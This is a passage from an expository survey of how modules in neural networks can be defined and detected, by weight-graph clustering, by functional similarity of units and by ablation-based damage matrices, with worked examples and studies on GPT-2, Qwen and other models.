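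Wang counts a channel only if its coupling stands out from that of other channels of the same type between heads the same number of layers apart. A statistical correction limits false discoveries to about 5%. Comparing channels with random orientation instead would connect nearly everything, because almost half of them are coupled more strongly than it would predict. Wang's criterion leaves 1,051 channels. Two heads are linked if at least one channel between them qualifies, and the link's strength is the number of qualifying channels, from one to three.

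Of the 144 heads, 133 form a single connected graph with 717 links. Wang used the Louvain algorithm to search for the division with the highest Q. The algorithm moves nodes between groups as long as Q rises, then repeats the process with whole groups. It found five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a Q of 0.283. Each community spans at least eight layers, so they are not simply stages of processing.

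The community of 30 includes all five of the model's main induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Wang had identified these heads by their behaviour, but the clustering used only the weights. If the communities were unrelated to induction, the chance of all five heads falling into the same one would be about 1 in 440. The five heads do similar things and may therefore have similar weights, so their grouping is not strong evidence that the whole community is a functional unit. It does show that clustering by weights can recover a known group of components.

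The map shows which heads could communicate but, as Wang notes, not whether they do on any given input. The head graph also leaves out GPT-2's neurons, whose couplings Wang measured separately.

### Choosing the null model

All these results depend on what we count as chance. When Filan and colleagues shuffled a pruned network, they moved its zeros as well as its remaining weights. The clustering might therefore come only from which connections survived pruning, with the sizes of their weights adding nothing. To test this, they also shuffled only the nonzero weights, which preserves the pattern of connections.

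They illustrate this test with a few representative networks, all of which were more clustered than their pattern of connections would predict. The full tables in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* show more mixed results. Seven of the ten MNIST networks trained without dropout were still more clustered than all their shuffled versions, but none of the ten Fashion-MNIST networks were. The one CIFAR-10 network that had been more clustered than all its ordinary shuffles was close to the middle of the shuffled range in this test.

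A defender of the structural view has a good reply to the charge that the clusters are not real, which is that missing connections are part of the structure. If training and pruning together removed the links between two groups, those groups are separate, whatever the sizes of the remaining weights. The stricter test still helps show where the clusters come from, and its results suggest that much of the clustering in the Fashion-MNIST networks was due to which connections survived.

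Neither kind of shuffle preserves the degree of each unit. If a trained network has a few units with very strong connections and many with weak ones, a shuffle spreads the strength more evenly, which can change the n-cut even if the network has no modules. The null model in Q avoids this problem because it preserves degrees.

The n-cut can also be low for uninteresting reasons. Filan and colleagues found that networks trained with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, sometimes had n-cuts near zero because small groups of units had become almost detached from the rest. They retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero. By contrast, pruned MNIST perceptrons trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights towards zero, had an average n-cut of 10.06, compared with 2.72 for their shuffles.

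The number of clusters also affects the results. With two clusters instead of four, none of the networks from the 2020 study trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST beat all its shuffles, but nine of the ten trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout did. The results for seven and ten clusters resembled those for four, and the researchers suggest that their findings hold as long as the number of clusters is not too small. The structural view needs no list of tasks, but the investigator must still make choices such as how many clusters to use.

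An algorithm that tries many divisions can reach a high Q even in a random graph by finding accidental clumps, because the formula subtracts only what we would expect for a division fixed in advance. For a random graph with $n$ nodes in which each pair has a link with probability $p$, a common approximation for the highest Q is $0.97\sqrt{(1-p)/(pn)}$. With 133 nodes and 717 links, this gives about 0.28, almost exactly the 0.283 for GPT-2's heads. The comparison is rough because Wang's links vary in strength and some heads have many more links than others, but it means that a Q of this size is not in itself evidence of communities.

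The stability of the communities is better evidence. When Wang repeated the search from ten random starting points, nine runs produced five communities and one produced six. The new divisions' agreement with the original averaged 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. The five induction heads were in the same community in every run. In a random graph, we would expect many different divisions to have nearly the same Q, and repeated searches to agree less.

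### The effect of layers

The standard null model for Q allows a link between any two units. In a perceptron, only units in adjacent layers can be linked, and this restriction alone can produce a high Q.

Suppose a network has twelve layers of equal width and every weight is the same size. It has no clusters in any useful sense, but we can divide it into four blocks of three consecutive layers. Eight of the eleven sets of connections between layers then fall inside blocks, a share of 0.73, compared with 0.25 expected under the null model. Q is therefore about 0.48, well above the value for the six-unit network with its two distinct chains. Most of this score arises because distant layers have no direct links.

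One remedy is a null model that allows only the connections the architecture permits. In the uniform network, the expected share would then equal the actual share, and Q would be zero. Filan and colleagues' shuffles have the same advantage, because they move weights only within a layer. Their comparisons between trained and shuffled networks are therefore safer than comparisons of raw n-cuts between architectures.

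Layers are less of a problem in the map of GPT-2, because a head can link to a head in any other layer. Only heads in the same layer cannot be linked, and they make up about one pair in thirteen. The formula for Q still includes some expected links for these pairs, but the error is probably small because every community extends over many layers. Wang also accounts for depth when selecting links, by comparing each pair of heads only with pairs the same distance apart.

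### Rescaling the units

We can change a network's weight graph without changing what the network computes. For example, in a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their summed input is negative, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$.

Suppose the hidden units in the six-unit network are ReLUs, and we rescale hidden unit A with $c = 10$. Its incoming weights change from 4 and 1 to 40 and 10, and its outgoing weights from 4 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.1. For the division into A units and B units, Q falls from 0.30 to 0.16 and the n-cut rises from 0.40 to 0.56. Output A is now linked more strongly to hidden unit B (1) than to hidden unit A (0.4). Moving output A into the B group raises Q to 0.18, so a search for the highest Q would no longer find the original groups.

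This is a serious objection to the claim that clusters in the graph are parts of the mechanism, since the mechanism behaves the same way in both cases. Comparing the network with shuffled versions of itself doesn't solve the problem, because a shuffle mixes the weights of rescaled units with those of other units.

Filan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a correction, which rescales each hidden unit so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias add up to 2 and adjusts its outgoing weights to compensate. Both versions of the six-unit network then produce the same graph. They use this correction when they train networks specifically to be clusterable, since training could otherwise lower the n-cut by rescaling alone. Ordinary training does not reward clustering, so there is less reason to expect rescaling to create clusters there, though it could still hide or distort them.

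The correction makes the graph unique, but only by convention. Fixing the size of the outgoing weights instead would also remove the ambiguity, but would generally give a different graph. A cluster is therefore more credible if it appears under several reasonable conventions.

Another solution is to use a measure that rescaling does not affect. Wang's coupling coefficient stays the same if we multiply either component's matrix by a nonzero number, because the number appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Rotating a head's internal coordinates does not change the coefficient either, and has no effect on what the head adds to the stream. But the coefficient measures only how well two components are aligned, so a head that adds almost nothing to the stream can have the same coupling as one that adds a great deal in the same directions.

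## The functional view: modules as groups of units that do the same job

On the functional view, a module is a group of units that do the same job, whether or not they connect to each other. Units in the same layer of a perceptron do not connect to each other, but two of them may respond to the same stroke of a handwritten digit and support the same answer. Clustering the weight graph can group them only indirectly, through units they both connect to.

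The best argument for this view is that wiring matters because of what it lets a network do. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) assume that structural modularity is useful only insofar as it supports distinct functions. They add that distinct functions often have to share information. Knowing what an object is helps a viewer work out where it is in a cluttered scene, so a network that identifies and locates objects well may have many links between its "what" units and its "where" units. A search for weakly connected groups could miss that these units do different jobs.

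The units that take part in the computation change with the input, even though the wiring stays the same. *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* gives the example of ReLU networks, which can switch off regions of a hidden layer depending on the input. The units that remain active together may form a group that exists only for some inputs.

### Upstream and downstream similarity

To find such groups, we need to know when two units do the same job. Lange and colleagues distinguish upstream similarity, in how units respond to inputs, from downstream similarity, in how changes to the units affect the output. They measure each in two ways. In these measures, $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $x$ is the input, $y$ is the list of output scores, $L$ is the loss (the error that training reduces), and angle brackets mean an average over test inputs.

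- Covariance (upstream) is $|\text{cov}(h_i,h_j)|$. It is large if the two activations vary together across inputs.
- Input sensitivity (upstream) is $\left|\left\langle \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x}\right\rangle\right|$. It is large if the same small changes to an input affect both units.
- Output sensitivity (downstream) is $\left|\left\langle \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\right\rangle\right|$. It is large if small changes to either unit affect the same outputs.
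- The loss Hessian (downstream) is $\left|\left\langle \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right\rangle\right|$. It is large if changing one unit alters how strongly the loss depends on the other.

Each measure also has a normalised version, which divides $S_{ij}$, the similarity of units $i$ and $j$, by $\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$. The normalised values do not change when we rescale a ReLU's incoming and outgoing weights, so they avoid one of the main problems with the weight graph.

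The two kinds of similarity can divide the same layer differently. Suppose units 1 and 2 have activation $s$, the size of an object, and units 3 and 4 have activation $b$, its brightness. The network's two outputs are $y_1 = h_1 + h_3$ and $y_2 = h_2 - h_4$, where $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$. If size and brightness vary independently, the upstream groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. But units 1 and 3 affect only the first output, and units 2 and 4 affect only the second, so the downstream groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Both divisions are correct, and they overlap in the arbitrary way that Wimsatt describes.

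### Clusters in 249 digit classifiers

To test whether this happens in trained networks, Lange and colleagues trained 270 perceptrons on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, under 30 settings of dropout and the L1 and L2 weight penalties. They discarded 21 networks with less than 80% accuracy, leaving 249. For each hidden layer and each similarity measure, they searched for the division with the highest Q. Q therefore measures clustering in the units' similarities here, not in their wiring.

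Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, especially on the upstream measures, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over many units. The number of clusters hardly changed, so they concluded that dropout makes the units within each cluster more alike. When training switches a unit off at random, a near-copy can supply the missing information. They suggest that this may also explain why Filan and colleagues found more clustering in the weights of networks trained with dropout. But a rise in Q may show only that a network has more copies of the same parts, and they concede that such redundancy has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module.

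The L2 penalty also raised Q, which they had not expected, while the L1 penalty had a weaker effect than they had predicted.

They then compared the clusters that different measures produced for the same layer of the same network. Measures of the same kind usually agreed well, but upstream and downstream measures agreed little with each other. The main exception was that upstream measures agreed moderately with unnormalised downstream measures under strong L1 penalties. In 500 untrained networks, the downstream measures already agreed with one another much as they did in trained networks, whereas the upstream measures agreed with one another only after training. Training only slightly increased the agreement between upstream and downstream measures.

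"Doing the same job" is therefore ambiguous in practice as well as in principle. Units that respond alike often have different effects, so a claim of functional modularity should specify which kind of similarity it concerns. The evidence is limited because these networks had only one task. Lange and colleagues note that it is unclear whether MNIST has a modular solution, and the number of clusters was about the same before and after training.

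### Task variance

Networks trained on many tasks offer a better chance of finding specialised groups. In 2019, neuroscientists trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks, most of them common in animal experiments, such as remembering the direction of a stimulus or responding in the opposite direction. For each unit and task, they computed the task variance, which is how much the unit's activation varies across that task's stimuli. They divided each unit's 20 task variances by the largest one, then used k-means to group units with similar profiles.

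One network of 256 units had about 15 clusters, each active mainly in a subset of the tasks. Units in the same cluster did the same job but could have quite different incoming and outgoing weights, because they responded most strongly to different stimulus directions.

The number of clusters depended heavily on the function that units apply to their summed input. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, is always positive and has no upper limit, while tanh ranges from −1 to 1. Among networks that learned all the tasks, over 80% of those with softplus or ReLU units had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or rectified tanh units had only two, the minimum the method allowed.

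Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, argue that tanh networks have similar clusters, but that these do not line up with single units. They believe that networks use orthogonal (perpendicular) subspaces for computations that might interfere with each other. If activations cannot be negative, two patterns of activity are orthogonal only if no unit is active in both, so separating the computations also separates the units. With tanh, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal even though both units are active in both. The subspace ablations by Saha and colleagues also support this explanation. But it may be incomplete, because networks with rectified tanh, which is never negative, also tended to have two clusters.

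Driscoll and colleagues computed the variance separately for each period of a task, such as the stimulus, the memory delay and the response. In networks trained on 15 tasks, they found clusters of units that shared a computation across tasks, such as holding a direction in memory. One cluster was active in delayed responses, and silencing it impaired only the tasks that required such responses. A module can therefore correspond to a step that several tasks share, and comparing only whole tasks may miss it.

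Katharina Dobs and colleagues reported in 2022 that a convolutional network trained on both faces and objects developed largely separate systems for the two. They identified the filters for each task by measuring how much removing them harmed performance, so this evidence is causal as well as functional.

### Modules in the Qwen language models

These experiments began with a list of tasks. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used an algorithm to group neurons and prompts at the same time. They recorded neuron activations in three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using only the feedforward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. They averaged the size of each neuron's activation over the tokens in each prompt, then standardised the results so that neurons could be compared.

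The algorithm divides the neurons into $K$ groups $U_1,\dots,U_K$ and the prompts into matching groups $S_1,\dots,S_K$. It tries to maximise

$$
\frac{\sum_k \sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}\;\times\;\frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}},
$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the standardised activation of neuron $i$ on prompt $j$. The first factor is the average activation inside the modules. The second is the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of prompts. It penalises very small modules. For example, two modules of size 50 have a harmonic mean of 50, while modules of size 90 and 10 have one of only 18. Starting from an ordinary clustering, the algorithm moves each neuron to the module that gives the highest score, does the same for each prompt, and repeats until nothing moves.

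To test the modules, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort new prompts into seven categories, such as mathematics and translation, using only the average activation of each module. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right 74% of the time with ten modules and 81% with 20, compared with 14% for random guessing. This shows that the modules carry information about the kind of prompt. But the best of the standard clustering methods reached 73% and 79%, so the test gives little reason to prefer the new division. The test also measures only decodability, which is whether a classifier can read information from the activations. It doesn't measure whether the model uses these groups separately.

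The same model's modules became more specific as $K$ rose. With ten modules, one was for algorithmic programming and another for writing. With 20, one module covered code analysis and debugging, another covered software and system programming, and writing had split into creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues see this as a hierarchy of functions, based on maps of the neurons and the modules' labels, but the algorithm does not require the finer modules to nest inside the coarser ones. Counting how many neurons in the three writing modules came from the original one would test the claim more directly.

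The labels also need caution. Yu and colleagues collected the prompts that activated each module most strongly and asked another language model what they had in common. With five modules, the answers included creative writing and competitive programming, but also "Short, Direct Queries", which describes the form of a prompt rather than a skill. A language model asked for a common theme will usually find one, so getting a sensible label for every module is weak evidence. Having the model label random groups of prompts as well would be a useful control.

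Yu and colleagues call their modules decoupled, but the decoupling results partly from their method, which assigns every neuron to exactly one module. They present this rule as a simplification that captures each neuron's primary function. They also kept only prompts that fitted a single category, which removed many cases where functions might overlap. They report no ablations, so their modules are functional in the narrow sense.

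### Communities in the residual stream

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) looked for groups of coordinates in the residual streams of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, recorded at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. At each depth, they correlated every coordinate with every other, kept the 20 strongest correlations for each, and searched the resulting graph for communities. They found between 6 and 87 communities at each depth.

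They then examined how each layer transforms the stream, using the layer's Jacobian, a matrix of how much a small change in each input coordinate changes each output coordinate. The communities accounted for more of the Jacobian's variation than random groups of the same sizes did, which suggests that the communities are related to the computation.

But this was also true of OLMo before training, when its weights were random. The communities beat the random groups in all 32 layers of the untrained model, by a wider margin than in any trained model. The architecture alone can therefore produce informative communities. Fernando and Guitchounts recommend that similar studies include an untrained network as a baseline. Yu and colleagues' comparisons with other clustering methods do not replace this baseline.

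As OLMo trained, small changes to coordinates whose correlations spread over several communities came to have larger effects than small changes to coordinates tied to one community. This difference was statistically significant in none of the 32 layers before training, in 14 partway through and in 24 at the end. Llama showed the same difference in 16 of its 32 layers. Gemma showed it in only 4 of 42 layers and showed the reverse in 13.

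These communities also depend on the coordinates. The rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe would not change the model's behaviour, but it would change the correlations between coordinates and possibly the communities. The functional view therefore avoids the problem of rescaled weights but has a similar problem with rotation.

### Tasks, cluster numbers and shared inputs

A functional division can only separate units that behave differently on the tasks tested. Suppose one unit responds only to French and another to any Romance language. If French is the only Romance language in the sample, the two units look identical, but adding Spanish would separate them.

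The number of clusters is often a choice as well. Driscoll and colleagues describe their threshold for separating clusters as arbitrary and say it sometimes led them to combine different clusters. Other researchers choose the number using a score for how well separated the clusters are. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* used such a score on networks trained on five tasks, trying every number from 2 to 20. The best number varied slightly between networks, so the exact count is less trustworthy than the pattern found in every network, in which one cluster was active in all tasks and others specialised in one or two.

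A correlation between units may also come from the data. In the four-unit example, suppose every large object in the test set is also bright, so that $s$ and $b$ are always equal. All four activations then rise and fall together, and covariance no longer separates size from brightness. Input sensitivity still separates them, because it depends on the effect of changing one property alone. Even with varied data, units 1 and 2 correlate only because they receive the same information, although they contribute to different outputs.

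Downstream measures deal with this problem by following a unit's effects. But Lange and colleagues calculate them from derivatives, which describe very small changes, and removing a unit is a large change. In the earlier network, the output is the larger of two chains' signals. If these are 1.0 and 0.9, the derivative with respect to the first signal is 1, which suggests that removing it would reduce the output by 1.0. The output actually falls by only 0.1, because the second signal takes over. For the same reason, a unit can respond to only one task and still not be needed for it.

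## The causal view: modules as parts that can be changed separately

On the causal view, a module is a part we can use to change one function while the others carry on as before. This view combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that damage is selective, so that removing a part impairs one function and spares another. The second is that the network consists of mechanisms, any one of which we could alter while the rest kept working as before. Most experiments on trained networks test the first claim, but finding selective damage doesn't establish the second.

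### Double dissociation and the damage matrix

The idea of selective damage comes from neuropsychology, which infers the parts of the mind from what patients lose after brain injuries. *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy* (Goldberg, 1995) states that the premise of a modular cortex rests on strong dissociations caused by injuries to small areas.

If a patient loses function A but keeps function B, A may just be harder than B. Suppose both draw on a common resource, and A needs 70% of it while B needs 40%. An injury that leaves 60% will impair only A. No level of this resource is enough for A but too little for B, so a second patient who keeps A and loses B rules out this explanation. Neuropsychologists value such pairs of cases, called double dissociations, for this reason. *Commentary on Thomas* mentions two that researchers have used to argue for separate mechanisms, one between abstract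 and concrete words and the other between regular and irregular past tenses.

A neuropsychologist has to wait for suitable patients, whereas someone studying a network can remove every part in turn and test every function. The results fill a damage matrix, which in the clearest possible double dissociation looks like this:

| Part removed | Loss in function A | Loss in function B |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 100% | 0% |
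| Part 2 | 0% | 100% |

### Altering one mechanism at a time

The claim about mechanisms comes from the philosophy of causation. On one influential view, a cause is something we could manipulate to change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that the manipulation has to be "surgical", meaning that it affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Giving patients a pill is not surgical if the act of giving it makes them feel better, because they may then recover even though the drug does nothing.

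The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a causal system as a set of equations, one for each variable. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations alone. In this tradition, a system is modular if we can make such replacements. Many statistical methods for finding causes rely on a related principle, the causal Markov condition. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, the philosophers Hausman and Woodward (1999) connect this principle to the idea that we can use causes to manipulate their effects, and argue that we cannot give up one without the other.

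Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, objects that many causal systems are not modular. The version of modularity she criticises requires every effect to have a cause of its own, which influences nothing else in the system except through that effect. Her counterexample is a toaster in which a lever moves the rack and breaks an electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing can move the rack separately while the toaster is intact. She adds that if modularity were universal, nobody could build a bomb that was impossible to defuse. She suggests that defenders of modularity may confuse what makes a causal claim true with what makes it easy to test. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledge gaps in their earlier argument and restate it, but they find some of her criticisms unpersuasive.

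A researcher can overwrite any unit's activation in a neural network, and every other unit will still apply its own rule to whatever it receives. Every network is therefore modular in Pearl's sense at the level of single units, even if each unit serves every function. Calling a network modular is informative only when the parts are larger and we identify them with functions. Like the toaster's parts, these may not be separately changeable. If a model represents two properties by the same direction, for example, no change along that direction can alter one without the other. Cartwright's objection also means that a network without separable mechanisms can still have a causal explanation.

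A damage matrix does not show whether such mechanisms exist. Suppose part 1 sends a signal $p$ and part 2 sends a signal $q$, and both are normally 1. The network performs function A correctly if $p + 0.1q$ exceeds 0.5, and function B correctly if $q + 0.1p$ does. If we set $p$ to 0, A fails because its total falls to 0.1, while B survives because its total is still 1. Setting $q$ to 0 has the opposite effect, so this network produces the ideal matrix above. But if we set $p$ to −6 instead, B's total falls to 0.4 and B fails too. Someone who relied on the matrix and retrained part 1 for a new task could break function B.

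The matrix didn't show the link because it covered only one kind of change, removal, and only whether each answer was right. A damage matrix can also fail to show that two mechanisms are separate. In the earlier network whose two chains detect the same edge, we can alter either chain without affecting how the other works, but the damage matrix contains only zeros.

### What to put in place of the missing part

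Whether an ablation removes a unit or a subspace, the result depends on the value that replaces the removed part, and each of the usual replacement values can give misleading results.

*Zero ablation* sets a unit's activation to zero. This is a natural choice for a unit that is usually inactive. But if a unit's activation always lies between 4 and 6, zero puts the network in a state it never normally enters, and later units may respond erratically. The unit may then seem necessary for functions it contributes nothing to, because the intervention itself disrupted them.

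*Mean ablation* replaces a unit's activation with its average over many inputs. Each value is reasonable by itself, but the combination may not be. Suppose one unit is at 10 and another at 0 on half the inputs, and the reverse on the other half. Ablating both units sets them both to 5, which never happens in normal use.

*Resampling ablation* replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another input, so the new value is one the network actually produces. If we replace several units' activations with values from the same input, those values are also consistent with each other. The new values may still conflict with the activations we left unchanged. The result also depends on which input we choose. If a unit detects cats and both inputs are pictures containing a cat, the swap will have little effect. If the other input calls for a different answer, the swap removes the unit's original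 contribution and also pushes the network towards that answer.

Ablation can also mislead because the rest of the network compensates, even though its weights stay fixed. Sometimes a backup already carries the same information, as in the two chains. Rescaling can also compensate, because many transformers scale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it. Suppose two components add perpendicular contributions of length 3 and 4, so the stream has length 5. Rescaling the stream to length 1 makes the contributions 0.6 and 0.8. If we remove the first component, the stream's length falls to 4, and rescaling makes the second contribution 1. If both contributions favour the correct answer, the total support falls from 1.4 to 1 instead of 0.8, so the removed component looks less important than it was.

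Compensation can also make a shared part look specialised. If functions A and B both rely on one part but only A has a backup, ablating that part will impair only B. The part will then look unrelated to A in the damage matrix. One remedy is to ablate the suspected backup at the same time.

### Subnetworks found by learned masks

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) looked for causal modules among weights instead of units. The researchers regarded units as little more than wires, which several computations may share even when they use different weights. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that kept or deleted each weight. A penalty favored deleting every weight that a chosen task didn't need, and the remaining weights were the candidate module. The researchers could then invert the mask to remove the module and keep the rest of the network.

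They used this method to test for specialisation, where different functions use different weights, and for reuse, where the network uses the same weights each time it performs the same function. Networks trained to add and multiply showed some specialisation. The two operations used the same input and output units, and they shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between.

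To test whether networks reuse mechanisms, the researchers trained them to add two separate pairs of numbers, modulo 100. The same adding mechanism could have served both pairs, but the networks learned addition twice. In one recurrent network, removing the weights needed for the first pair reduced accuracy on that pair from 100% to 2% but left accuracy on the second pair at 100%. Removing the weights for the second pair had almost exactly the reverse effect.

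This double dissociation is very clean, but both parts do the same job. It therefore shows that the network handles the two pairs separately, not that it has separate mechanisms for different kinds of computation. The researchers concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

They also trained masks on CIFAR-10 photographs with one class left out, so that the masks could delete any weights needed only for that class. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing class but only slightly on the others. When the missing class was aeroplanes, the network tended to classify them as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

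Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, applied masks to the steps of a single task. A network had to pick the odd one out of four images. In the other three, one shape was both inside another and touching it. The network could either learn this arrangement as a whole or compute "inside" and "touching" in separate subroutines. The researchers trained a mask for each subroutine, then tested the resulting subnetwork, and the network without it, on cases that depended on one subroutine or the other. They call the property they tested for structural compositionality, but it is causal modularity in the sense used here because they test it by ablation.

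The convolutional networks often passed, as did a small language model given similar tasks about grammatical agreement. Results for other networks were mixed. In some networks trained on a rule about touching and number, a small, separable subnetwork computed touching, while the computation of number was more spread out.

A mask can sometimes isolate a working subnetwork in weights that were never trained on the task, so Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on networks with random weights. Three of their results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from this baseline, but the rest did. They also trained their networks without dropout, because dropout makes a network more robust to the removal of a subnetwork, and this compensation can hide a part's role. The method requires the researcher to name the subroutines in advance.

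### Four kinds of task in six language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest damage matrix discussed here. The study tested whether language models separate four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. Its 46 tasks comprised 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. The six models came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and had 24 billion to 123 billion parameters.

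Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". To find the neurons that mattered for a task, the researchers used attribution patching, which gives neuron $i$ the score

$$
(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i},
$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative. A neuron scores highly if its activation differs between the two problems and that difference favours the right answer. The score estimates the effect of swapping the neuron's activation without performing a separate experiment for each neuron. The researchers added up the scores for each task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons in the feedforward layers, between 1,311 and 2,523 in each model.

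They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task had 1,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 229 neurons in the same domain and 58 in different domains. A clustering algorithm given only these overlaps largely recovered the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

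The domains are still far from independent. Two random selections of this size would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share many more neurons than chance would predict. Tasks in the same domain also differ in most of their top neurons. A domain in these models is therefore a group of partly overlapping sets of neurons, with no single set that all its tasks use.

Attribution scores are only estimates, so Han and colleagues also ablated the top neurons for one task and tested the model on each of the others. They replaced each activation with its value on the alternative version of the problem, a form of resampling ablation. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The losses varied widely between domains:

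| Domain | Loss on its other tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss when other domains' neurons are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language is the most clearly separable domain. For social reasoning, the differences are in the same direction but are not statistically significant (p = 0.074 for damage to other domains and 0.146 for damage from them). Formal reasoning dominates the average loss of 25.9 points within a domain because it supplies 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks. Some of its tasks are very similar, such as addition in digits and addition in words. Giving each domain equal weight lowers this average to about 19 points, which is still much larger than the loss across domains.

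The choice of ablation matters even more. The researchers compared three methods on one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Tasks in the same domain lost the following numbers of percentage points:

| Domain | Alternative input | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

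With mean or zero ablation, losses across domains were between 0.3 and 1.3 points, so the damage was selective whichever method the researchers used. As they expected, silencing the neurons did much less harm than giving them misleading values. The larger losses from misleading values show that these neurons can steer the model towards a wrong answer, but not that the model depends on them to that extent. The smaller losses suggest that the model can often work without them, either because other neurons do the same work or because the model compensates for their loss.

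The overlap might also come from vocabulary, since tasks about feelings share words that tasks about falling objects don't use. Han and colleagues therefore ran the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. It solved both problems in 77% of language pairs, but in only 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social pairs. In the overlap analysis, GPT-2 separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not clearly separate those kinds from each other.

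This is good evidence that the tasks and the method do not create the pattern by themselves, but weaker evidence that the pattern comes from reasoning, because GPT-2 differs from the other models in size and training as well as in ability. One of the six models at an early stage of training would be a closer control. The researchers also compared the prompts' wording using four measures of similarity in meaning. The best measure recovered the domains with an agreement score of only 0.39, and the domains still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers adjusted for each measure.

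The evidence for selective damage in these models is therefore strong for language and formal reasoning but weaker for social reasoning. A 2026 experiment on academic subjects had a null result.

### Dissociations without modules

The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice objected that a system without modules can also produce double dissociations. Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) supported this with a network that simulates reading. Damage to one pathway mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while damage to another mainly impaired the reading of concrete ones. The network had no module for either kind of word, because it used both pathways to read both kinds.

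Random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. If a neuropsychologist studied one patient of each kind, the pair would look like evidence for two modules, even though both injuries might be in the same place. A defender of modules can still argue that the two pathways were separate parts with different roles, even if the roles were not "abstract" and "concrete".

Random damage is more likely to produce lopsided results in a small network, where a few units can have a large effect. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* examined small networks trained on two tasks and considered how their dissociations might scale up to more realistic networks. Researchers can reduce the role of luck by damaging a network many times and reporting all the results, which neuropsychologists can't do. Han and colleagues did something similar by testing every pair of tasks.

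But a double dissociation can occur without modules even when it is not due to chance. Suppose ten units contribute to functions A and B, and the losses from removing several units add up. Unit 1 supplies 10/55 of function A, unit 2 supplies 9/55, and so on down to 1/55 for unit 10. For function B, the shares run in the opposite order. Removing the first three units reduces function A by 27/55, or 49%, and function B by 6/55, or 11%. Removing the last three does the reverse. This is a clear double dissociation, but each unit differs only slightly from the next, so there is no natural place to draw a boundary.

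Now compare a network with a sharp boundary. Units 1 to 5 each supply 9/50 of function A and 1/50 of function B, and units 6 to 10 do the opposite. The table shows the losses in A and B for each network:

| Units removed | Gradual network | Sharp network |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 49% and 11% | 54% and 6% |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 11% and 49% | 6% and 54% |
| 5 only | 11% and 9% | 18% and 2% |
| 6 only | 9% and 11% | 2% and 18% |

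The large lesions at either end have much the same effect in both networks. The difference appears only when we remove the middle units one at a time. Removing units 5 and 6 together would hide the difference, because each function would lose 20% in both networks.

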